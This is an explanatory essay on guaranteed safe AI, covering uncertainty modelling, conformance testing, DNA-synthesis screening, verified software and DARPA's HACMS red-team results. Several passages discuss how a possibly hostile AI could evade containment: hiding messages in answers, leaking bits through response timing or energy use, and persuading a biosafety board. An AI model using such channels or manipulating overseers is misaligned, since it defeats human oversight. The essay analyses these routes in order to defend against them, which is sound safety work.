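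Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, studied what happens when people connect models that contain both known probabilities and Knightian unknowns. To adapt their example to the tank, suppose a valve may be stuck open and nobody can say how likely that is. On hot days, which are half of all days, a stuck valve warms the tank by 10 degrees, and on cold days it cools the tank by 10. The average effect is zero, however likely the valve is to be stuck. But if the software treats the valve on hot days and the valve on cold days as separate unknowns, it has to allow for a valve that sticks only on hot days or only on cold days, so its range for the average effect widens to between −5 and 5 degrees.

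They solved this by naming each unknown. Parts of a program that use the same name share the same unknown, and different names stand for unrelated ones. Liell-Cock and Staton proved that this never gives wider bounds than the standard method and sometimes gives narrower ones. This would matter for the connected models that Dalrymple wanted. For example, a grid model and an epidemic model might both depend on how cold the winter is, and treating that as two unrelated unknowns would make the combined predictions needlessly vague.

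*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) turns the idea into a working programming language called IMP. In one example, a robot needs two successful moves to reach its goal, and each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. IMP calculates that the robot reaches the goal in two moves with a probability between 0.36 and 0.81.

IMP finds such exact bounds by trying every combination of extreme values. Each new unknown doubles the number of combinations, so 30 unknowns would require more than a billion. A quicker method makes a single pass and always returns sound bounds, but it can treat an unknown shared by two parts of a program as two independent unknowns. In a program with the same structure as the valve example, it returned −5 to 5 when the exact answer was 0. A third method searches for the worst case by gradient descent and may fail to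 find it, so it cannot support a guarantee by itself. Engineers may have to accept loose bounds even when they know exactly what they are unsure about, because exact bounds take too long to compute.

### Table tennis and the dispute over feasibility

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that this approach can work for the systems people worry about. In reply to Ammann, he called it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations are feasible without being vacuous, meaning that they allow so much that they prove nothing useful. His talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* suggests a reason, which is that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. The fouled tank is a small example, since nobody can choose a margin for a process they don't know exists.

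Dalrymple and colleagues responded to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argued that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and that if an AI can do that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the AI's model only has to be right about one plan that works, while a sound model has to include every way that things could go wrong. The AI's model might also be impossible for people to read. So dangerous AI would be evidence that good predictive models can exist, but much weaker evidence for sound models that people can audit.

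They had better evidence from engineering. They pointed out that engineers have written adequate models by hand for controllers in aircraft and self-driving cars, where the surroundings are known or controllable. Ammann also cited aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles as present or near-future applications.

Ammann's most detailed example was a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024) describes how the robot learned to play in a simulation fitted to real data. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The developers represented it with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann used this to argue that a model can work without describing everything below its level of detail. She acknowledged that the springs had no certified error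 bound, and suggested a runtime monitor and a backup controller as protection.

A more recent robot from Sony AI gives a better idea of what such a bound would require. In *Physics Models for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Professional-Level Robot Table Tennis*, Conti, Yang and colleagues (2026) improved the simulation behind a robot that competes with professional players. They used data from 277 games, including about 11,000 contacts between the ball and the robot's bat. From the ball's motion just before it hit the bat, they predicted where each shot would land. The median error was 15 centimetres, down from 37 with a standard model. By their account, a robot with the larger error can do little more than get the ball back, while one with the smaller error can choose which part of the table to hit.

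A sound model would need a limit on the largest error, which can't be inferred from the median. A quarter of the predictions missed by more than about 25 centimetres, on a table whose halves are each 1.37 metres long. The errors were worst when the ball hit the bat far from its centre, near an edge or the logo embossed on the rubber. Conti and colleagues also fitted the bat model to only one combination of rubber, blade and ball. Before fitting, they discarded flights that their equation for the ball's motion could not match to within 20 millimetres, because these were mostly labelling errors. Discarding them is sensible for improving average accuracy, but anyone claiming soundness would have to show that every discarded flight was an error.

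Opponents make this harder. Conti and colleagues expected skilled players to search for shots the robot cannot handle, so even a small inaccuracy could become a weakness to exploit repeatedly. They listed the earlier DeepMind work among projects that kept spin low by hampering the human player. A model can therefore seem adequate until someone is free to look for its faults and has a reason to do so.

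The robots show that a simplified model can be good enough to win at table tennis, where a bad prediction loses a point. They don't show whether useful sound models are feasible, because neither team tried to build one. Tang and Althoff (2024) came closer to building one in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*. They took a simple model of robots that touch things and added enough uncertainty to cover every behaviour they had recorded. They tested this on two robots with three joints each, and reported that it could substantially reduce the testing needed in industrial applications. This is some evidence against Hatfield-Dodds, though for much simpler systems than he had in mind.

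### Testing whether a model covers reality

Tang and Althoff's method is a form of conformance testing, in which engineers record what the real system does and check that the model allows it. The usual standard, reachset conformance, requires the model's range of possible outputs at each moment to contain every output the real system could produce. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) presents this as a systematic way to build the overapproximations that safety proofs need. But *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) acknowledges that engineers can check conformance only on a finite number of samples and cannot prove it in general.

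For the tank, the test is easy. The engineers log the temperature and the heating, and calculate each disturbance as

w = x(t+1) − 0.9x(t) − u

They then use the largest value in the log as the model's bound. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, generalised this to models with several kinds of uncertainty. Their software finds the smallest margins with which the model covers every recording. If it adjusts d margins using n recordings, then on average the chance that the model covers a new recording is at least

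1 − d/(n + 1)

The tank has one margin, so 99 day-long recordings give 99%. If a heatwave raises disturbances to 2.5 on one random day a year, there is a 76% chance that none of the recordings includes a heatwave. The 99% figure would still be correct, since one day in 365 is less than 1%, but the tank could overheat about once a year.

Higher coverage requires much more data. For a pendulum with five margins, Lützow and colleagues calculated that 500 recordings are enough for 95% coverage, with less than a one-in-a-million chance that the data were misleadingly favourable. Reaching 98% takes about 1,160 recordings. By the same formula, 99.9999% coverage would take about 23 million.

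The method did well in their experiments. They simulated a pendulum 5% longer than the one in the model, so the equations were wrong, much like those of the fouled tank, but the added margins made up for the error. Coverage fell below the level guaranteed with 99% confidence in only 5 of 2,400 trials, when up to 24 would have been acceptable. For a simulated drone 5% heavier than its model, 200 recordings gave at least 90% coverage in all 50 trials. Two competing methods fell short of 90% in up to 12 and 16 of the trials.

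Lützow and colleagues also used measurements from a real industrial robot. Friction changes so abruptly near zero speed that, for some of the models, the limit the researchers calculated on one source of error grew without bound, and more data would not solve this problem.

Engineers also have to match the test to the specification. Suppose the tank might crack if its temperature changed by more than 5 degrees in a minute. A model that treats sunlight as unknown but constant all day could still allow the right range of temperatures at every minute, which would make it reachset-conformant. But it would leave out the sudden jumps that passing clouds cause, so a proof that the temperature never jumps would not carry over to the real tank. For such specifications, the model has to reproduce whole recordings, not just the range at each moment. Lützow and colleagues found that the models they had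 fitted only to the ranges reproduced none of the new recordings.

Like the statistical bounds on perception error, these coverage figures hold only if future runs resemble the recordings. Lützow and colleagues pointed out that if engineers choose especially demanding tests, the guarantee applies to that mix of tests and not to ordinary operation. Any number of logs from a clean tank can't show how a fouled one behaves, and the engineers could test fouled surfaces only if they had thought of fouling.

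### Measuring the error of a simulator

Real recordings are expensive, and making them in dangerous situations may be unacceptable, so researchers often collect data from a simulator. They then have to bound both the difference between the model and the simulator and the difference between the simulator and reality.

In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) studied the difference between the model and the simulator. They first tested a controller for a small wheeled robot. The controller's designers had assumed that the simulator was deterministic. When the researchers ran it 1,000 times from the same starting point in a simulator with realistic randomness, the robot collided with obstacles 44 times.

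Sangeerth and colleagues' remedy is a function γ(x, u) that limits how far the model's prediction can be from the simulator's average result for each state x and action u. Because this limit varies, it can be tighter than a single worst-case margin where the error is small. In the fouled tank, for example, the error is 0.03x, which is 0.3 at 10 degrees and 1.5 at 50. They estimate γ by running the simulator many times from many states, assuming that its behaviour changes smoothly between those states and that its randomness is limited. They also assume that the simulator closely approximates reality, so their guarantee does not cover the simulator's own errors.

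Researchers need real data again to bound those errors. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) splits the gap between simulation and reality into differences in starting conditions and differences in how the system changes. Its tests need more real runs when a controller has less slack, which is roughly the margin by which the controller beats the permitted limit.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) describes two common ways to correct for a simulator's errors. Researchers can assume a limit on the error, in which case the certificate depends on their assumption. Or they can measure the error with matched trials, for example by having a robot move the same box from the same position in the simulator and in reality. Matched trials are practical for a box, but the paper warns that they may be impossible when nobody can reliably reproduce a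 real situation in the simulator. Grid engineers would have this problem with a rare storm, because they might have only one real storm to compare with their simulations and an incomplete record of the conditions when it began.

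## Disputed cases: DNA synthesis, misinformation and human psychology

Critics of guaranteed safe AI have pressed its proponents on subjects that people know much less about than power grids, such as what an unfamiliar piece of DNA would do in a human body, or what a persuasive AI could talk someone into. Grid engineers may have poor records of a rare storm, but they know which lines it could bring down and what a blackout is.

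### DNA synthesis and Dickson's Limitation 2

Dalrymple and colleagues listed eight example applications in the GS AI paper, and said that some were feasible soon while others were too ambitious to have been built yet. In Example 4.7, an AI screens requests to make DNA and similar molecules. It must reject sequences that could help produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances that damage health, and accept sequences with beneficial uses. For each sequence, it must verify that the risk of "harmful applications" stays below a conservative limit. The paper describes the world model in a single line, as the relationship between molecular structures and disease.

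That line covers a large part of biology and medicine. The word "applications" also makes human behaviour part of the problem, because the same molecule can be a medicine or a poison depending on who uses it and how.

Tegmark and Omohundro had been just as ambitious a year earlier. They imagined terrorists using AI to create a virus, and wrote that safe infrastructure could stop them at every stage. AI systems would design only molecules that were "provably safe for humans", and synthesis machines would not run without a proof of safety.

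Dickson used Example 4.7 to argue for his Limitation 2, that nobody will obtain strong proofs about threats that are hard to model formally. He thought these included "most or all of the AI threats of greatest concern". He wrote that a DNA sequence can do harm in many ways, and that even the narrow question of whether a new virus would harm people is extremely difficult. He believed that answering it precisely would require simulating the virus and a whole human body over several years.

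He compared this with a simulation from 2022, which he took to be about the limit of the science at the time. Researchers at the University of Illinois had modelled 20 minutes in the life of a single cell of two billion atoms. They chose a "minimal" cell because a human one would have been too complicated. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a year contains about 26,000 periods of 20 minutes, so simulating a body for one year would take nearly a billion billion times as much work, even if human cells were as simple as the minimal one and never affected each other.

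The simulation would also need starting data, and on this point Dickson cited Google's map of a brain fragment. A map of the whole brain at the same level of detail would fill 1.4 billion one-terabyte drives. People had checked only a few hundred of the fragment's roughly 50,000 cells for errors, and Viren Jain, one of the scientists behind the map, thought a whole-brain map was unlikely in the next few decades.

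Hatfield-Dodds criticised Tegmark and Omohundro's version in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that they were asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". By his account, about 40% of the RNA in humans is unknown, and a proof would also need quantum chemistry. Better theorem proving alone would not remove this obstacle, because a proof cannot use facts that nobody has discovered. However, the thousand years is a figure of speech, and AI may well speed up biology a great deal.

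### Ammann's cautious test for viruses

Ammann agreed in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that exact prediction is infeasible. Predicting how many times a particular person would cough after catching a virus would take impossible amounts of measurement and computation. But she argued that guaranteeing a virus will not infect people takes far less of both.

Her argument relies on the fact that a virus must enter a human cell to infect it. Researchers could check every protein the virus codes for against every protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair would let the virus in. If none would, the virus could not infect anyone, whatever scientists still did not know about the rest of the body. This is a sound overapproximation, because the test treats every virus that could enter a cell as dangerous, including those that would do no harm once inside. Each comparison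 involves only a tiny patch of cell membrane, so researchers would not have to simulate all 36 trillion cells in the body.

This is a good answer to Dickson's claim that only a full simulation would do. But biologists would still have the difficult work of compiling a complete list of the surface proteins, including any that only some people have, and building a model of how proteins interact that never misses a real match. Hatfield-Dodds's point about undiscovered biology applies to both. The test also covers only viruses, whereas Example 4.7 includes toxic substances. Dickson also noted that a sequence can do harm without being a virus.

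False alarms could be a problem too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a harmless virus has 10 proteins and human cells have 3,000 kinds of surface protein, which makes 30,000 pairs. If the model wrongly reports a match for 1 pair in 10,000, and its errors are independent, then

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^30,000 ≈ 95%

The test would reject almost every harmless virus. For it to reject only 3% of them, the model could make a false match for no more than about 1 pair in a million. Adjusting the model so that it never misses a dangerous match would tend to produce more false ones.

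Ammann acknowledged that the test would rule out some helpful gene therapies and useful drugs. She therefore sketched a further step in which scientists would build up a stock of antibodies to neutralise each suspicious protein. Machines would block a sequence only if no antibody could be developed against its protein, and a system would monitor the environment for the others. She called the result a "civilisational immune system" and said it was beyond current capabilities.

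The extra step would make the scheme less restrictive but weaken the guarantee. If a sequence passes the original test and the model is sound, the sequence cannot get a virus into a human cell. If the sequence fails but scientists have an antibody, they know only that a remedy exists, and people's safety depends on whether hospitals can make enough of it in time.

### Omohundro's approved list

In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro gave a different reply to Hatfield-Dodds. He wrote that he and Tegmark assumed a "whitelist" of allowed DNA sequences, drawn up by people such as a biosafety board. They wanted to prove that a rogue AI could not make the synthesis machine produce anything else. He said they "certainly weren't proposing" an automatic system to decide which sequences are safe for humans.

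This is hard to reconcile with their paper's demand for designs that are "provably safe for humans". The GS AI paper also contains both an ambitious version (Example 4.7) and a modest one. Its list of easier tasks includes building synthesis machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. A commenter on Dickson's post accused him of attacking the ambitious version and ignoring the modest one, but both papers do contain the ambitious version.

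With an approved list, the argument for safety becomes:

1. Every sequence the machine makes is on the list.
2. Every sequence on the list is safe.
3. Therefore, every sequence the machine makes is safe.

Engineers would prove the claim about the machine. This is much more realistic than proving something about the human body, because people design the machine and can keep it simple. In Omohundro's version, a governing body would add a cryptographic signature to each approved sequence, and the machine would check the signature before starting work. Secure hardware would erase its keys if it detected tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro use the term "provable contract" for this kind of arrangement, in which secure hardware checks a formal rule before allowing a physical action. Omohundro was still promoting provable contracts as a way to constrain powerful AI in *Regulating AGI* in 2025.

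The proof does not show that everything on the list is safe, because that is a claim about biology. The board would have to judge each sequence using the same incomplete science that Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds described. Even if an AI could not bypass the machine's checks, it might persuade the board to approve a dangerous sequence.

Omohundro's proposal would still be useful. A board's decisions have little effect unless machines enforce them, and he complained that anybody can make anything with today's machines. An approved list is also safer than a list of banned pathogens because it blocks unfamiliar sequences by default.

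A list of approved sequences also blocks harmless unfamiliar ones. In a comment on *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, a 2024 summary of discussions between Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, Hatfield-Dodds asked supporters of GS AI to describe a world model and a safety specification for a biology laboratory that would prevent unsafe outcomes without also preventing the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on biosecurity. Researchers like Esvelt need to make things that no approval board has seen before. A short list would delay their work, while a quick approval process would give the board less time to notice a danger.

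Hatfield-Dodds also argued that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around the technology. A perfect proof about one synthesis machine would not protect anyone from a machine elsewhere that had no such check.

### Misinformation

Dickson's other example for Limitation 2 was a chatbot whose answers might spread misinformation. A virus at least does its damage inside bodies, which scientists can study, but a person who receives a chatbot's answer might post it online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, and the modellers cannot know which. Dickson concluded that they would not even know which parts of the world, or whose minds, to include in the model.

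They would also struggle to define the harm. Dickson pointed out that true statements and genuine photographs can mislead people who see them out of context. For example, a chatbot might correctly report that 40 people fell ill in the week after a vaccination campaign. Whether this is misleading depends on how many people fall ill in an ordinary week, and on whether the reader knows that. A specification that required every statement to be true would allow the answer either way, but one that banned any statement that could mislead somebody would forbid nearly everything.

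Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that a person should be able to require an AI that provably "never lies". They also suggested that large numbers of persuasive bots could not manipulate the media if every account needed "proof of humanness". Like the approved list, this requirement replaces the hard question of whether a message misleads with the easier one of who sent it. It might greatly reduce the number of fake accounts, but humans spread falsehoods too, and a real person could post text written by a chatbot.

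Ammann conceded that she did not think GS AI was a promising way to make chatbots safe, because natural language is so open that a formal specification of safety "seems intractable". More generally, she thought the approach was less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless modellers can use the law of large numbers to average over many people.

Engineers can predict demand on an electricity grid without knowing anything about any particular household, because households' choices average out. If each of a million households has a 10% chance of boiling a kettle in a given minute, and they decide independently, the number that do will almost always be within 1,000 of 100,000. Rumours do not average out in this way, because people are more likely to believe and repeat something when others around them already do, so one answer from a chatbot could reach nobody or millions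 of people.

### Human psychology and the one-bit limit

Excluding chatbots from GS AI does not remove the problem of human psychology. Ammann presented GS AI as a way to benefit from AI systems that might be unsafe to talk to, because they could model and exploit human psychology. A commenter on her post, who had done part of a PhD in program synthesis (the automatic writing of programs), expected GS AI to fail on this problem. They asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it.

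A sound model of a person would have to allow for every reaction that a message could provoke, including those of people who have handed their savings to swindlers or joined cults. It might then be impossible to prove any conversation safe. To justify a narrower model, researchers would need evidence that no message can push people beyond some limit. But they can only test messages that humans or existing AI systems can write, and the danger comes from an AI more persuasive than any of these.

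Ammann's post contains a way around the problem, which she offered as a defence against steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocent-looking material. A powerful AI might produce a design that meets the specification but contains a hidden message in its details. She proposed that the AI should have to prove that its answer is unique as well as correct. For an answer a, it would have to prove

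Correct(a), and for every b, if Correct(b) then b = a

The AI can then only give the one correct answer or decline, and that choice carries at most one bit of information. The answer could be a thousand pages long, but the question determines every word of it, so the AI cannot adapt the text to its reader.

If a question has k correct answers, and the AI may also decline, its choice can carry up to

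log₂(k + 1) bits

Suppose engineers ask for a grid schedule with 1,000 settings, each of which has two equally good values. There are 2^1,000 correct schedules, so the AI could encode about 1,000 bits in its choice, enough for a short paragraph of plain text. The engineers could remove this freedom by asking for the cheapest schedule and adding a rule for breaking ties. But the AI would then have to prove that no cheaper schedule exists, which can be much harder than proving that a schedule is safe. Ammann suggested a compromise for such cases, in which the verifier would limit how much information the AI's choice could carry without requiring a single answer.

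Another commenter used this idea to answer the question about psychology, suggesting a cautious model in which people are safe from any attack of fewer than N bits. If each use of the AI conveyed at most one bit, people would be safe as long as they used it fewer than N times.

This replaces an impossible model of the mind with a single number, but the same commenter listed several problems with it. Nobody knows a safe value for N. The value probably depends on the period over which the bits arrive, since 1,000 hostile bits in a minute could do more damage than 1,000 spread over a year. Drugs and diseases also affect people's minds, so other proofs would have to cover the physical surroundings.

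The AI might also communicate through a side channel, such as how long it takes to answer. If it can choose among eight noticeably different delays, each use conveys up to four bits: one from whether it answers and three from when. Engineers could close this channel by releasing every response after the same delay, but they would have to find other channels before they could close them. The commenter mentioned energy use and the tools researchers use to look inside the AI as possible channels.

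The sceptical commenter had already asked for an estimate of how much economically valuable work AI could do if powerful AI were limited to tasks where people can verify that an answer is correct and unique. The reply about N bits did not include one. Some valuable questions have a single answer, such as whether a theorem is true or which delivery route is shortest. But there are many good ways to design a bridge or write a report, and a customer usually wants the AI to use its judgement in choosing one.

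The limit would not protect the people who build the world model either, because the suggestions they get from AI modelling assistants have no unique correct form. Ammann proposed using narrow AI systems for this work, so the auditors' safety would depend on those systems being too limited, or too well-behaved, to manipulate them.

### Whether a narrower scope answers the critics

In *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), a version of the programme thesis, ARIA aimed for a demonstration in "at least one narrow domain". Ammann likewise recommended GS AI for subjects that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and wrote that it was not a solution to every risk from AI. This narrow scope avoids many of the objections above but raises a different one.

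Hatfield-Dodds complained that supporters use closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible and open ones to argue that it is important. He acknowledged that the two arguments often come from different people. Tegmark, for example, justified his demand for proof by imagining an adversary who starts a nuclear war or creates a "designer pandemic". But Ammann made both kinds of argument in the same post, excluding chatbots as too open and listing a defence against engineered viruses among the benefits.

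The two arguments are compatible if guarantees in narrow domains reduce wider dangers, and Ammann argued that they would. A rogue AI could do less damage if power grids, water supplies and important software were secure, and securing them does not require modelling the attacker's mind. Each application might be narrow, but people could use the same workflow to produce many of them.

This approach works better when a threat has to pass through something defenders control. Anyone who wants to make a dangerous virus needs physical equipment, so checks on that equipment could help even if biologists never learn to predict what every DNA sequence does. The checks would have to cover nearly all the equipment, because an attacker would look for a machine without them. Misinformation can do harm just by being read, and there is no comparable equipment to check.

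Even closed domains can be hard to specify. *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* proposed a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody could pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this a "beautifully compact crux" for the whole approach. He offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to 10 to 1, that by the end of 2026 nobody would have tried it or the attempt would have failed. One commenter, apparently a co-author of the GS AI paper, wanted to take the bet. The participants then had to discuss what counts as picking a lock, including whether it covers a robot arm taking the key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket.

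Another commenter on the same post raised the scope complaint with Omohundro, who had been talking about proofs that voting systems and prediction markets work as designed. The commenter thought this modest aim made the work more feasible, but said that it did nothing about AI-made bioweapons and so could not be an alternative to pausing AI development. Omohundro answered that this aim was only the initial stage, and that more advanced solutions would need a foundation of unbreakable hardware and correct software.

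Supporters who restrict GS AI to well-understood domains therefore accept Limitation 2 for chatbots and for persuasion in general. For biology, their partial answer is to put guarantees on the equipment and let people judge the sequences. To show that the restricted method also deals with "the AI threats of greatest concern", they would need to estimate how much of the danger has to pass through equipment they can secure. Neither Ammann nor Omohundro offered such an estimate.

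## Where errors remain in verified systems, and what attackers do with them

Protecting equipment such as DNA synthesis machines and power grids largely means securing the software and chips that run it. Engineers have proved properties of software and chips for decades, so we can use their record to test the critics' claim that a proof only moves the problem elsewhere. If that were true, verified systems would fail about as often as other systems, but for different reasons.

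### A helicopter under attack

The most demanding test came from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA to build vehicles that hackers could not take over. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the agency hired professional hackers as a "red team" and gave them six weeks with the vehicles, their documents and source code. At the start of the programme, the red team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could take control of a small quadcopter from its operator in flight. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, they could also have crashed Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that flies with or without pilots, or sent it anywhere they liked.

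The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software and proved that it never reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, which rules out a large class of hacks. They also proved that it discards any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and that any valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually gets to the motors. They assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers could not touch the vehicle. Jamming could still stop messages from arriving. The red team spent another six weeks on the new version and failed to break in.

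In the next phase, the researchers added seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. Its 10,000 lines of code come with about 480,000 lines of proof that the kernel behaves as its specification describes, and that no program can change another's data unless the system's access rules allow it. The flight-critical software ran in one compartment, and an ordinary Linux system with a camera application ran in another. This time the red team started with full administrator access to the Linux compartment. They wrecked the camera application while the quadcopter was flying but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight.

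In February 2017, the Little Bird flew normally while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. DARPA (2025) reports that two test pilots were on board for the final demonstration. Four years later, DARPA took the quadcopter to the hacker conference DEF CON and invited people to attack it. No one succeeded, as Gernot (2021) announced on the seL4 mailing list.

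These results count against the idea that a proof merely moves the problem. In the time they had, skilled attackers with the source code found no gap between the model and the real machine that they could exploit. But the proofs were only part of the reason. The original quadcopter had no security at all, and the researchers also added authentication and rewrote much of the code in safer programming languages.

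*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the seL4 proofs do not cover timing channels, which can leak secrets through how long a program takes to do something. The argument from theorems about the kernel to the security of the whole helicopter was also still informal. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025), a more recent work on seL4, lists the assumptions behind its proofs about drivers, including that the processor follows its official specification.

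The theorems also concern who can control the aircraft, not whether it flies safely. In a simulation, Collins Aerospace (2025) ran unmodified software for coordinating several drones in a compartment on seL4. The kernel can confine such a program without any model of how it makes decisions, which would be very useful if the program were an AI. But the proofs don't guarantee that the program will choose a safe route.

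### Collision avoidance and a Mars landing

ACAS X comes closer to what proponents of guaranteed safe AI promise, because its proof concerns the movement of aircraft. The system warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them whether to climb or descend. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and his co-authors published a formal analysis of it in 2015. A commenter on Dickson's post cited the analysis as evidence that such verification was already mature, and said that American aviation authorities had since put the system into use.

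Another commenter read the paper and replied that it had proved only part of the problem, using a realistic but simplified model. The proof assumed that aircraft respond correctly to instructions and have no mechanical faults. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a pilot who climbs when the system says to descend, much like the disobedient pilots in McCarthy's airport. The analysis also uncovered many issues that the researchers then had to investigate with simulations. It covered more of the physical world than Dickson's Limitation 1 suggests, but its guarantee still depended on pilots following instructions.

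Omohundro agreed that, for some time, engineers would have to combine verified components in unproven ways. He added that every unproven aspect is a potential vulnerability.

Dickson's own example was the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck on part of the lander's navigation computer. It examined every state the design could reach from any legal input, whereas ordinary tests sample only some of them. This ruled out design bugs in that part of the computer but not defective transistors, and it did not cover the physical landing.

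According to the figures Dickson cited, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and programming errors account for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from 50% to 40%. These averages combine very different spacecraft, so they are a poor guide to the risk for Perseverance. But they show that much of a mission's risk can come from causes that even a flawless proof of its software would not cover.

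### Counting the faults

A successful flight or landing says little about how many faults remain. Researchers have learned more by searching verified software for faults and recording where they were. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, studied three research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data consistent across several computers, even when some of them crash or messages get lost. The researchers read the code, tested it and found 16 faults:

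| Part of the system | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface between the proved code and the network or disk | 11 | A server crashed when a client's request arrived in more than one piece |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a client program tested the wrong variable, so it always passed |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program if it ran with incompatible libraries |
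| Proved protocols | 0 | |

Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems. This is impressive because the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, are the hardest part to get right. The study took more than eight months and included a specific search for protocol bugs. Many of the known bugs they examined in mature, unverified systems were in the protocols.

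One of the 11 interface faults is a borderline case. When a computer running Verdi fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others, the lead computer crashed because one of its functions ran out of memory. Software had generated this function from proved code, and it followed the proved steps correctly, but the proof did not cover how much memory those steps would need.

The remaining faults were serious. Nine of the 11 interface faults could make a server crash or stop responding, and others lost data. But the faults were concentrated in components at the boundary, which typically had only a few hundred lines of code, while the three systems together had more than 100,000. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no interface faults. Knowing where to look also made testing easier. Fonseca and colleagues built tests aimed only at the boundary, and these detected 13 of the 16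 faults.

IronFleet's specification shows why such counts involve judgement. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the program's protection against carrying out the same request twice, and it still passed verification. They counted the specification's omission of this protection as a fault because most users would expect it. The developers answered that they had known about the omission and did not consider the protection part of the property they were proving.

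A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for a processor, and CompCert is a compiler for the language C with a proof that its translations preserve the program's meaning. Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years feeding randomly generated programs to C compilers, and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). A few were in CompCert, but Fisher and colleagues explain that these were in its front end, which nobody had verified at the time, and in its model of the hardware.

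Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle stages of translation, which the proof covered, in every compiler except CompCert. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes their finding that by early 2011, the version of CompCert then in development was the only compiler they could not catch producing a wrong translation, despite about six years of processor time spent trying. CompCert's developers later extended the proof to the front end.

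Ordinary compilers have since caught up on this kind of test. John Regehr, one of Yang's co-authors, later ran a million random programs through a newer CompCert and the popular compiler GCC, and found no errors in CompCert and one in GCC. In another million, he found none in CompCert, GCC or a third compiler, Clang. Heavy testing and repair can therefore come close to the results of proof when the inputs are random, but attackers do not choose their inputs at random.

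These studies contradict the strong form of the relocation argument, because proof removed nearly all the faults within its scope. The remaining faults were concentrated in the specifications, interfaces and assumptions at the proof's boundary. However, that boundary was small in these cases and mostly made up of things people had designed, such as network connections and disks. A power grid has a much larger boundary, which includes the weather and the grid's customers, and nobody can inspect those as they can source code. The smaller boundary of software systems is one attraction of the programme's later turn towards cybersecurity.

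### When AI writes the code and the proof

The same pattern appears in software written largely by AI. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) describes lean-zip, a file-compression library that Kim Morrison, one of Lean's core developers, built in about two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. Its main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any file under one gibibyte returns exactly the original. This is a strong correctness claim, but it would also be true of a program that never made a file smaller.

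*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports an attempt to break the library. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent testing the code would not learn it was verified and give up. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found two faults elsewhere. An attacker could make an unverified part of the archive handling fail, and Lean's runtime, the software underlying every Lean program, had a memory error. In an online discussion started by bumbledraven (2026), a commenter objected to the title because neither bug was in the proved code.

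Specifications are a bigger problem. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used three AI agents to audit CLEVER, which contains 161 small programming tasks with human-written specifications. The agents found apparent errors in 80 of the specifications, about half, and CLEVER's developers accepted every finding. An earlier automated test had flagged only 18. For the tasks with sound specifications, the best agent wrote programs and proved them correct 92.3% of the time.

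AI can also help find such errors by proving that a specification is faulty. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for building whole verified software projects, let AI agents try to show that a specification contradicted the reference program, or that no program could ever meet it. This exposed 38 defects in 9 of the 43 released projects. When no program can meet a specification, every attempt at a proof will fail, which is a sign that something is wrong. There is no such sign when a specification is too loose, and Sosso and colleagues noticed that CLEVER's specifications tended to be too loose.

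*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) states the relocation argument in the critics' terms: "Zero trust moves trust; it does not remove it." In that project, AI agents built verified programs to check the output of untrusted software. Independent reviewers then found faults that the agents' own tests had missed, both in the specifications and in the trusted code. No human had read the part of the trusted code that converted input files into a form the checkers could use.

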